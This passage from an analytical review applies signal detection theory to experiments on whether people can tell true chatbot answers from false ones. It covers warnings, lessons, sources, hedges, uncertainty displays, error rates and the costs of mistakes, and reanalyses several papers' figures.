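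In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. In the second and third experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people rejected the wrong recommendations and how often they rejected right ones. The right ones included are for pictures with the reverse split, where the majority was just as narrow.

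| Experiment | Information about errors | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 71% | 5% |
| | "80% correct" | 80% | 6% |
| | "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 71% | 6% |
| | General warning | 83% | 6% |
| 3 | None | 65% | 3% |
| | General warning | 68% | 5% |

In the first two experiments, people who read about the AI's errors caught considerably more of them and rejected few additional right recommendations, which is what a useful warning should achieve. Hit rates rose by 16 points with the "20% wrong" message and 12 points with the general warning, while false alarms rose by two points at most. Calculated from the group rates, d' rose from about 2.2 to 2.6 with the first message and from about 2.1 to 2.5 with the second. These d' values are approximate because they pool people who followed the AI's wrong recommendations nearly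 every time with people who rarely did.

The third experiment used the same general warning as the second, but warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly while the AI was on. The average increase in the hit rate across the two experiments was about eight points, so the general warning probably helps in this task, but by less than the second experiment suggested.

Vicente and Matute read some of their results too favorably. They conclude that stating the error rate protects people better than stating the accuracy rate. Their evidence is that only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group with no information, and it did so only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. But the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other. The third experiment, in which participants later classified pictures without the AI, has the same problem. On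 the kind of picture the AI had always misclassified, people who had read the warning made errors 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't read it and 6% for those who had never had AI advice. The researchers infer that the warning helped, since only the unwarned group differed significantly from the people who had worked alone. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the later benefit is plausible but uncertain.

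Warnings may have worked better here than in Peters and Scharlau's experiments because the AI's recommendations were easy to check. In the third experiment, people without AI advice misclassified only 4% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, so a person who doubted a recommendation could usually tell whether it was right by looking at the picture again. The warning may therefore have lowered people's criterion for checking, and checking then let them distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

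Bo and colleagues tested the same disclaimer on two quite different tasks. Their 400 participants answered two LSAT questions, which test reasoning about a short text, and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. After giving a first answer, each participant saw advice from GPT-4o that was either left plain, given a disclaimer reminding people to verify the information, marked with colors where the model was uncertain, or reworded so that people had to work out the final answer themselves.

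The next table covers only cases where the participant and the AI disagreed. In the bean task, advice counts as right if it was closer to the truth than the participant's own estimate, and as rejected if the participant moved that estimate no more than halfway toward the advice.

| Task | Form of the advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
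| | Disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| | Uncertainty marked | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| | Answer left implicit | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| Beans | Plain | 39% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| | Disclaimer | 47% | 26% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| | Uncertainty marked | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| | Answer left implicit | 55% | 55% | 0.00 | −0.13 |

With the beans, the disclaimer produced almost purely blanket skepticism. People rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice, c fell by 0.20, and d' stayed the same. With the LSAT questions, they rejected more of the wrong advice and slightly less of the right advice, so d' rose from 0.26 to 0.70.

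One possible reason is that participants could check the AI's advice on the LSAT questions. They weren't supposed to consult outside sources, but they could reread the text and see whether the AI's argument held up. They couldn't check advice about the jars this way, because many of the beans were hidden behind others. This explanation also fits Vicente and Matute's results, but it was proposed after the results were known. An experiment could test it by giving everyone the same warning and varying only how easy the advice is to check.

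The LSAT result is also uncertain. Bo and colleagues judged each form of advice mainly by the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed. The disclaimer improved this ratio on the LSAT with a p-value of .04, but this was the only significant result among 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, including three definitions of following advice for the beans. With about 170 disagreements in each LSAT group, a rough 95% interval for the gain in d' is −0.1 to 1.0.

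The other two forms of advice mostly made people rely on the AI less. On the LSAT, both made people reject wrong advice significantly more often. People also rejected right advice more often, but that increase was not significant for either form, so the exact tradeoff is unclear. On the bean task, leaving out the final answer removed any sign of discernment. People had to finish the calculation to learn what the AI recommended, and many may have decided it wasn't worth the effort. Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions reduce overreliance but generally do not make reliance more appropriate.

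### Lessons that include practice

A longer lesson can let people practice judging answers instead of just reading about errors. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. They then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it, evaluated the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

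Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| | Poor prompts rejected | Good prompts rejected | Average d' for prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0.28 |
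| Workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 0.53 |

The workshop pupils rejected more of the poor prompts, but the difference in d' was not significant (p = .15). Here d' measures how well pupils recognized poor prompts, not false answers.

Clerc and colleagues found no difference in response bias, but they measured it with β, the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the criterion. When discernment is low, the curves nearly coincide and β stays close to 1 for almost any criterion. Calculated from the rates in the table, c falls from 0.62 to 0.35, while β falls only from 1.27 to 1.24. An unchanged β is therefore weak evidence that the pupils' criterion stayed the same, and they may well have become more willing to reject prompts in general.

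The results for chatbot answers are more promising than those for prompts. Pupils who had accepted a suggested prompt also judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct. In the workshop group, these judgments depended more on whether the prompt had been good or poor (odds ratio for the difference between the groups = 2.52, p = .012). This would be a gain of very roughly 0.5 on the d' scale.

However, the comparison includes only the prompts that pupils chose to accept, and the two groups accepted different ones. The researchers also assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and nobody measured pupils' science ability beforehand. Any of these could have produced part of the difference.

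The workshop may also have made false alarms less harmful to pupils' scores. Pupils who had not attended scored about 4 points lower out of 20 on problems where they replaced a good prompt with their own than on problems where they accepted it. Workshop pupils scored no lower on average when they replaced a good prompt, perhaps because they had learned to write a decent one themselves. They also asked follow-up questions after 59% of the poor prompts they accepted, compared with 28% in the other group. Their final scores were slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

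These pupils could act on their doubts by asking the chatbot again, which may produce a good answer. Many of the Estonian students had no way to act on theirs, and someone who rejects a wrong solution but can't solve the puzzle still ends up with a wrong answer.

Lessons much shorter than two hours may also work. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. If that result holds up, the text must have improved discernment, because moving the criterion alone can't reduce both mistakes. A lesson's content may matter more than its length. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which telling people where a particular AI system tended to fail improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task.

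## Experiments that change the answer itself

Designers can change the chatbot's answers instead of warning or teaching users. They can add an explanation, links to sources, or a statement of the model's confidence. Any of these may change how many answers people accept. But a feature can improve discernment only if it differs between true and false answers, or leads people to something that does, such as a web page that contradicts a false answer. Otherwise, it can only make people more or less likely to accept all answers, true or false.

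### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. For every question, participants saw an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers were a single sentence, and others came with a paragraph of explanation, three sources, or both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer, right or wrong, was correct. Participants could open the sources but weren't supposed to search the web themselves.

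The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, with d' and c calculated from those rates.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed with true answers | Agreed with false answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

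Explanations mainly moved the criterion. They raised c by about 0.25 whether or not the answer also had sources, so people needed more doubt before they rejected an answer. The change in d' was small and uncertain (a gain of 0.17 without sources and a loss of 0.05 with them). Explanations may not have helped people tell true answers from false ones because they seemed equally good for both. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 when an explanation supported a true answer and 5.51 when it supported a false one.

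The paper also reports a highly significant interaction, in which explanations made participants more accurate when Theta was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers scored agreement with Theta as correct when Theta was right and incorrect when it was wrong, so anything that raises agreement in both cases will produce this pattern, whether or not it changes discernment.

Sources had nearly the opposite effect, hardly changing c but raising d' by 0.49 without an explanation and by 0.27 with one. A rough 95% interval for the first gain is 0.2 to 0.8, while the second could be due to chance.

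These sources were real and relevant, and most of their information was accurate, so a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. When people opened at least one source, they rejected 37% of false answers and 18% of true ones, for a d' of 0.57. When they had sources but opened none, they rejected 24% of false answers and 25% of true ones, and d' was about zero. People chose whether to click, so more careful participants may have clicked more often. But the difference is consistent with sources helping mostly because people could check the answer against them. Invented references, or links to unrelated articles, might only make a false answer look better supported.

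Most people didn't check. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and those who did still accepted 63% of the false answers.

Some explanations also contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70% of the false answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those whose explanations did not.

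All the contradictions were in false answers, so the study could not measure how often people reject a true answer that contains one (the false alarm rate). People may have noticed that the contradiction undermined Theta's conclusion, or they may reject any answer with a visible slip, even a true one with one wrong figure. Only three of the twelve questions had a contradictory explanation, and people may have found the false answers to those three less convincing even without the contradiction. A better test would also put contradictions into some true answers, and show each answer both with and without one.

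### Why people agreed more with false answers

Without explanations or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of false answers but only 67.2% of true ones. This gives a d' below zero, which means that participants doubted true answers more often than false ones and would have done better by reversing all their decisions.

The choice of questions produced this result. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they wrote 32 based on two National Geographic Kids books of surprising facts and tried them on 50 people. They kept the 12 that fewer than half of them got right. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so a score below that means the question misleads people. One question asked whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Many people would say yes, but echidnas lay eggs too. When Theta gave the wrong answer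 to a question like this, it often confirmed what participants already thought.

Suppose, as a simple model, that people adopt the chatbot's answer 45% of the time, regardless of what they think, and otherwise give the answer they would have given alone. They never judge whether the chatbot's answer is sound.

| Would be right without help | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
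| 40% | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| 50% | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| 60% | 78% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 89% | 56% | 1.08 |

The first row closely matches the experiment's baseline. In the other rows, people treat the chatbot exactly the same way, but the questions are easier, and d' rises from below zero to above 1. A d' calculated from agreement therefore depends on what people already believe about the questions as well as on how well they judge the chatbot's answers. Researchers can make d' negative by keeping only misleading questions, or make the same people look discerning by keeping only questions that most people know.

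Kim and colleagues recognize that the reversed baseline probably comes from their materials and doesn't apply generally. In an earlier part of the same project, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and math questions they had not selected for low scores. Participants' final answers agreed with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right, and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Those numbers are small, and participants could ask follow-up questions, but discernment was clearly positive.

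The comparisons between types of answer are more reliable than the values of d' themselves, because the researchers assigned questions to the types at random. If the questions were unusually misleading, they were equally misleading with and without sources. However, the size of the benefit from sources may differ for other questions. Sources can correct a mistaken belief only if people have one, and they may add little when people already know the answer.

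Selecting hard questions is reasonable if the aim is to study false answers that agree with common misconceptions. To estimate how well people catch a chatbot's errors in general, researchers would need questions similar to the ones people ask chatbots, with errors the chatbot actually makes. It would also help to ask a separate group the same questions without a chatbot and report their scores next to d'.

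### A polite chatbot and a problem with denominators

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave students a quiz of 30 difficult questions with four options each. A simulated chatbot gave 120 of them a true answer to 21 questions and a false answer to the other nine. Its tone was neutral for 68 students, and it used polite phrases such as "with respect" for the other 52. Another 76 students had no chatbot and got 39% right, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the questions were hard but not misleading overall.

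The published results suggest that politeness made a small difference to discernment. A' was 0.79 with the neutral chatbot and 0.80 with the polite one, while B'' rose from 0.10 to 0.20. Accepting a true answer counts as a hit in the paper, so the higher B'' means that students were less willing to accept answers.

The rates behind these measures are hard to reconcile with the quiz scores. For the polite chatbot, the paper gives a hit rate of 0.62 and a false alarm rate of 0.20. If these mean that students accepted 62% of the true answers and 20% of the false ones, they would have got about 13 of the 21 questions the chatbot answered correctly, because anyone who rejects a true answer picks a wrong option. They would also have rejected about seven of the nine false answers. Even if they had then chosen the right option every time, they would have scored about 67%, below the reported 69%.

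The variation between students points to the same problem. Each student had only nine false answers, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.13 or 0.14 in their acceptance rates, but the reported standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.06.

Both difficulties disappear if the published rates are shares of all 30 questions. The note under the results table defines them that way, although the main text describes them as rates within each kind of answer. On this reading, students with the polite chatbot accepted true answers on 62% of all questions, which is 89% of the 21 true answers. They accepted false answers on 20% of all questions, which is 67% of the nine false answers. Their score could then be between 62% and 72%, which includes the reported 69%.

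| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Published "hits" | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Published "false alarms" | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Published A' | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| True answers accepted, recalculated | 91% | 89% |
| False answers accepted, recalculated | 83% | 67% |
| A', recalculated | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| d', recalculated | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| c, recalculated | 1.17 | 0.82 |

The recalculated figures are inferred from the published table, and only the raw data could confirm them. But putting the published rates into the formulas for A' and B'' gives almost exactly the published values, so those measures seem to use the same denominators too.

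If the inference is right, students were much worse at catching false answers than the paper suggests, and politeness helped more. The main finding, that students with the polite chatbot accepted significantly fewer false answers, holds either way, because dividing every student's rate by the same number does not affect a test of the difference between the groups. The groups accepted true answers at nearly the same rate.

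The conclusion that politeness made students more cautious in general is less certain. The recalculated c falls, which fits that conclusion, but B'' recalculated with the paper's own labels goes from −0.28 to −0.37, which would mean students became more willing to accept answers. Acceptance of true answers changed so little that there is not much evidence of a general shift.

It is also uncertain whether politeness itself helped. Pak and colleagues had a chatbot rewrite the neutral answers in a polite tone, which sometimes changed more than the tone. One false answer said an invented architect, Giancarlo Fabbroni, designed Hearst Castle. The polite version added that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which sounds like a hint that the claim is doubtful. The polite version of the true answer, which named Julia Morgan, had no such hint. If other false answers contained similar phrases,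 students may have responded to signs of doubt that the true answers lacked. The researchers suggest that politeness made students pay more attention, since students rated the task as more mentally demanding when the answers were polite.

### Answers that express doubt

A chatbot can also say that it isn't sure. How much this helps depends on which answers it hedges. Suppose a chatbot hedges on 60% of its false answers and 20% of its true ones. A user who rejects every hedged answer and accepts the rest will have a d' of 1.09, even if she knows nothing about the subject. If the chatbot hedges on 40% of both kinds, the same user will reject 40% of both, and her d' will be zero. In both cases, her score measures how well the chatbot's hedges distinguish false answers from true ones.

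Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a trivia game about capital cities. In one version, participants saw only the opening words of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to rely on it or look it up later. They relied on about 90% of confident openings and about 10% of hesitant ones. They also relied on about 90% of plain statements, so they seem to have treated the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

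In another version, participants saw full answers and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. When the hedges matched the truth perfectly, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. The researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones, so the true figure is probably lower. When the chatbot gave a few confident false answers early in the game, participants relied on them 73% of the time. These participants still made more mistakes than the first group after the confident errors stopped. People had learned to judge answers by their wording, so they had little protection against confident errors.

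Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges that were unrelated to whether an answer was right. Their 404 participants answered medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional search engine that was wrong half the time. In two of the groups, the search engine hedged on a random half of its answers. Hedges in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced agreement with the search engine and made participants' final answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

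Participants could not have used these hedges to pick out the false answers. But they were free to consult other sources, so a hedge may have prompted them to check. A lower criterion for judging an answer false could also have raised accuracy without any checking, because half the answers were false and people tended to accept too many. An increase in accuracy alone can't separate these explanations.

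### Marking uncertainty in more detail

A long answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims, so a single hedge may be too crude. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing uncertainty in more detail. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three groups also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. Everyone could open links and search the web.

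| Uncertainty shown for | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 17% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Individual words | 43% | 11% | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| Reasoning steps | 48% | 18% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| The whole answer | 45% | 23% | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Shading individual words made people more trusting. Agreement with the model rose from 67% to 73%, by similar amounts for true and false answers. The rates in the table come from the paper's main text. Slightly different rates elsewhere in the paper also show little change in discernment, with a d' of 0.99 without shading and 0.97 with it. A modest change in either direction is still possible, since each rate comes from only 48 people judging four answers each.

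The shading showed how low a probability the model had assigned to each word. A low probability can reflect uncertainty about a fact, or it can mean that several other words would have fitted equally well. Words in a false claim can also have high probabilities, so much of a false answer may have little or no shading, and users may take the unmarked parts as confirmed. Villavicencio and colleagues left the scores uncorrected for overconfidence because they wanted to test what current systems would realistically show. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of better scores.

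Bo and colleagues' colored marks had the opposite effect on law school questions, leading people to reject more of both right and wrong advice. Such marks can apparently either reassure or alarm people, so showing uncertainty won't necessarily make them more careful.

Discernment was lowest with scores for the whole answer. The change in d' of −0.30 (rough 95% interval −0.7 to 0.1) could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

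Showing people scores for reasoning steps barely changed their final decisions but reduced checking. With the scores, people opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56% and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The scores may have let people reach equally good decisions with less effort, or they may have discouraged checks that would matter more on other questions.

### What the model's confidence could tell users

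Before designing a display, researchers can measure how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this with how well users tell them apart when they read the model's explanations. Users read each answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. This is a more direct measure than agreement because users don't have to choose an answer of their own.

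The researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". The table shows the AUC for each, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
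| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If doubt is normally distributed with the same spread for correct and wrong answers, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d' of about 0.3, and 0.75 to a d' of almost 1. The models had a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. These are older models, so the numbers may not apply to current ones, but researchers can make the same comparison for any model whose confidence they can measure.

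The choice of questions also affects AUC. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high. If the spread were perfectly even from 0 to 1, a model whose confidence always matched its accuracy would have an AUC of only 0.83, because answers given with 60% confidence would still be wrong 40% of the time. If the model had been about 90% confident on every question, its AUC would have been close to 0.5.

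In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Users were more confident when explanations were long than when they were short, and least confident when they saw only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, and the data favored no difference by about four to one. Length therefore affected the criterion, much as the presence of an explanation did in the experiment with Theta.

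The researchers also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Each question had appeared with low-, medium- and high-confidence wording for different users, and the researchers kept only the judgments where the wording fit the model's confidence. In that subset, users separated right answers from wrong ones better than users who had read the default explanations. Because the researchers selected these judgments from existing data, users never experienced a chatbot whose hedges they could learn to trust. They might do better with practice, as Zhou and colleagues' participants did.

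When the wording matched the model's confidence, users' discernment improved, but the answers they chose on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, users chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognize that an answer was doubtful, but most had no specialist knowledge to help them choose among the other three options.

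## When more skepticism helps: the share of wrong answers and the cost of mistakes

A warning that only makes people more suspicious produces more hits and more false alarms. Whether their decisions improve depends on how many of the answers are false and how much harm each kind of mistake does. For example, believing a wrong dose of a medicine can do far more harm than needlessly looking up a correct one.

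### The same warning with few and many errors

The users in the earlier example rejected 40% of false answers and 10% of true ones before a warning. After the warning, they rejected 60% of false answers and 22% of true ones. Their d' was about 1.03 both times. Suppose they judge 1,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are false | | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | Right decisions |
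|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Before the warning | 20 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 87.5% |
| | After the warning | 30 of 50 | 209 of 950 | 77.1% |
| 50% | Before the warning | 200 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 65.0% |
| | After the warning | 300 of 500 | 110 of 500 | 69.0% |

When 5% of the answers are false, users catch 10 more errors after the warning but reject 114 more true answers. When half are false, they catch 100 more errors and reject 60 more true answers.

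A user who moves from the old criterion to the new one starts rejecting an additional 20% of all false answers and 12% of all true ones. If 5% of answers are false, 92% of the newly rejected answers will be true.

If p is the share of answers that are false, the warning adds 0.20p hits and 0.12(1 − p) false alarms per answer. The two are equal when p = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.20), or 37.5%. Below that share, the warning reduces the number of right decisions.

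Counting right decisions treats both mistakes as equally bad. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, the warning is worthwhile when:

0.20 × p × M > 0.12 × (1 − p) × A

With 5% false, M must be more than 11.4 times A. That is the 114 extra false alarms divided by the 10 extra hits.

These thresholds apply only to this warning, and they rise as people become more suspicious. Suppose a second warning led the same users to reject 90% of false answers instead of 60%, and 60% of true answers instead of 22%. It would increase correct decisions only if more than 56% of the answers were false.

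Better discernment, unlike more skepticism, leads to more correct decisions whatever the share of false answers. Users who learned to reject 60% of false answers while still rejecting only 10% of true ones would decide correctly 88.5% of the time if 5% of answers were false, and 75% of the time if half were. But with 5% false, even they would do worse than someone who accepted everything, who would be right 95% of the time.

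### The best criterion

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula for the expected value of any criterion. It multiplies the value of each of the four outcomes by how often it occurs and adds the results. The best criterion has the highest total.

There is a shorter way to find it. Suppose an answer causes a certain amount of doubt, and false answers cause that much doubt L times as often as true ones do. L is called the likelihood ratio. The user should reject the answer if p × L × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, so the best criterion is the point where:

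L = [(1 − p) / p] × [A / M]

If doubt follows two normal curves of equal width, the logarithm of L is d' times the distance from the midpoint between the curves. Dividing by d' therefore gives the best value of c:

c* = ln(L) / d'

When 5% of the answers are false and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, L is 19. For users with a d' of 1.03, c* is then 2.86, which means they should reject about 1% of the false answers and hardly any of the true ones, or about one answer in 1,000 overall. Their doubt is too weak a sign of error to outweigh the fact that 95% of the answers are true.

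The next table shows how often the same users should reject answers for other shares and costs.

| Share false | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | c* | False answers to reject | True answers to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Equal | 2.86 | 1% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 10 times | 0.62 | 46% | 13% |
| 5% | 50 times | −0.94 | 93% | 66% |
| 20% | Equal | 1.35 | 20% | 3% |
| 20% | 10 times | −0.89 | 92% | 65% |
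| 50% | Equal | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 10 times | −2.24 | 99.7% | 96% |

People with weak discernment therefore do best to rely almost entirely on the share of wrong answers and the costs of mistakes, and to accept or reject almost every answer when these strongly favor doing so. People with strong discernment can judge each answer on its merits. If d' is 3, 5% of answers are false, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, a user who decides optimally rejects 70% of the false answers and fewer than 1% of the true ones, and makes the right decision 98% of the time.

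The harm a mistake does also varies from one answer to the next. Lynn and colleagues use the example of a commuter who looks at the sky and decides whether to cycle or drive, and who minds heavy rain much more than light rain. They calculate that the best criterion for the average harm is not halfway between the best criteria for low and high harm. A chatbot user who can't tell which answers would be dangerous if wrong should use the average harm, which a few very harmful errors can dominate. If she can tell, she should have a separate criterion for each kind. For instance, she might accept nearly everything about films and doubt most of what she reads about medicines. She would be no better at recognizing false answers about either, but her mistakes would do her less harm.

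It is less clear that people adjust this way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human supervision of AI, lists the perceived downsides of errors and of stepping in as influences on how supervisors interpret what they see. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked important work more closely and readily accepted low-stakes output. But Lynn and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did not easily adapt their criterion to the stated payoffs. The interviewees may have described their intentions more accurately than their behavior.

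### When checking pays

So far we have assumed that a user who doubts an answer can only reject it. In practice she can often look it up, and this is the best argument for general skepticism. A false alarm then wastes only the time it takes to find out that the answer was right.

Suppose a check costs k and always gives the right result, and the user thinks an answer has a probability q of being false. Accepting it costs q × M on average, rejecting it costs (1 − q) × A, and checking it costs k. Checking is cheapest when:

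k / M < q < 1 − k / A

An error is too unlikely to be worth looking for if its probability is below this range, and if it is above the range, the user may as well reject the answer without checking.

Suppose a check takes one minute, a needless rejection wastes five, and a missed error wastes an hour. The user should then check any answer with a probability of error between 1.7% and 80%. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are false, she should check even an answer she has no particular reason to doubt.

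A user can still rely on the signs of doubt to decide which answers to leave unchecked. The formula for the best criterion also applies here, with k / (M − k) in place of A / M, because checking a true answer wastes k and checking a false one saves M − k. The next table gives the total cost of 1,000 answers, 5% of them false, for users with a d' of 1.03.

| | Answers checked | Errors missed | Total cost |
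|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 50 | 3,000 minutes |
| Check what they doubt, before the warning | 115 | 30 | 1,915 minutes |
| Check what they doubt, after the warning | 239 | 20 | 1,439 minutes |
| Use the best criterion for checking | 732 | 3 | about 890 minutes |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 minutes |

The same warning that lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 77.1% now saves nearly eight hours. Users make 124 more checks and catch 10 more errors, so the warning saves time whenever a missed error wastes more time than 12.4 checks take. If a missed error wasted only ten minutes instead of an hour, the best user would check about 12% of the answers, almost exactly the share these users checked before the warning.

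Checks are less useful when they sometimes give the wrong result. If each check is right 90% of the time, checking is worthwhile only for answers with at least a 2.8% chance of being false, up from 1.7%. The threshold rises much further if false answers usually pass the check, as an invented reference does when its DOI opens a real article.

M should measure how much worse off the user is if she believes the false answer than if she does whatever she would do otherwise. If she has no better answer to replace it with, as often happened in Puppart and Aru's experiment, M may be much smaller than the full harm of the error.

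### How people respond when errors are rare

People change their criterion when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in searches of luggage and medical images. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, demonstrated it with dashboard camera videos. Sixteen licensed drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. After every clip, they learned whether they were right. Half the clips contained a hazard in one session, and 4% did in the other.

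| Clips with a hazard | Hazards missed | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 8.6% | 2.31 | 0.24 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 1.4% | 2.53 | 0.99 |

The drivers missed more than twice as many hazards when hazards were rare, but their ability to tell hazards from non-hazards (d') did not change significantly. They needed more evidence before they reported a hazard.

This change was sensible if both mistakes are equally bad. The drivers judged about 97% of the clips correctly in the 4% session, but would have judged only 91% correctly with their error rates from the other session. The formula for the best criterion suggests they should have moved even further, to a c of about 1.26. On a real road the change would be bad, because failing to brake for a pedestrian is far worse than braking for nothing.

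In a further experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues lowered the share to 1%, and drivers missed 57% of the hazards. Half the participants had read that people often miss rare events and that they should take care to look for them, but this made no significant difference. The result is only weak evidence against such a warning, because each group had just 16 people and each person saw only five hazards at the 1% level. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a warning will fix the problem.

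Feedback mattered much more. When participants no longer found out after each clip whether they had been right, they missed 27% of rare hazards and 24% of common ones, not a significant difference. They apparently needed feedback to learn how rare the hazards were, or at least to act on that knowledge.

Chatbot users get feedback only on some answers. Someone who checks a correct answer learns that she didn't need to check, but if she accepts a false one, she may never find out. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers get similarly one-sided feedback from braking unnecessarily, which may make them less likely to respond to real hazards. Such feedback could raise chatbot users' criterion even when errors are not especially rare. Nobody seems to have tested that directly, though some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that they stopped checking an AI system's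 work once it had done well for a while.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, separated the share of errors people learn about from the share they face. On a platform where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images, 290 participants looked for cancerous white blood cells. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed a cancerous cell. The other third came with feedback, and the researchers set the cancerous share of these at either 20% or 50%.

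When 20% of the images in both sets showed cancerous cells, participants missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10 to 15% of the healthy ones. When half the feedback images showed cancerous cells, the feedback changed participants' criterion for calling a cell cancerous. They missed fewer cancerous cells in the other set too but raised more false alarms, even though the share of cancerous cells in that set was still 20%.

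That tradeoff may be good when people are looking for cancer cells, but it is a reason for caution about lessons that teach people to judge chatbot answers. A teacher who uses equal numbers of true and false examples, and tells students each time whether they were right, may also teach them to expect errors half the time. A student with a d' of 1.03 and the best criterion for that error rate would be right about 70% of the time. If she kept that criterion with a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time, she would still be right about 70% of the time, while accepting every answer would make her right 95% of the time.

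Asking several people doesn't remove the effect, because they tend to err in the same direction. In a laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and participants missed 51% of those images on average. Taking the majority vote of seven participants increased the share missed.

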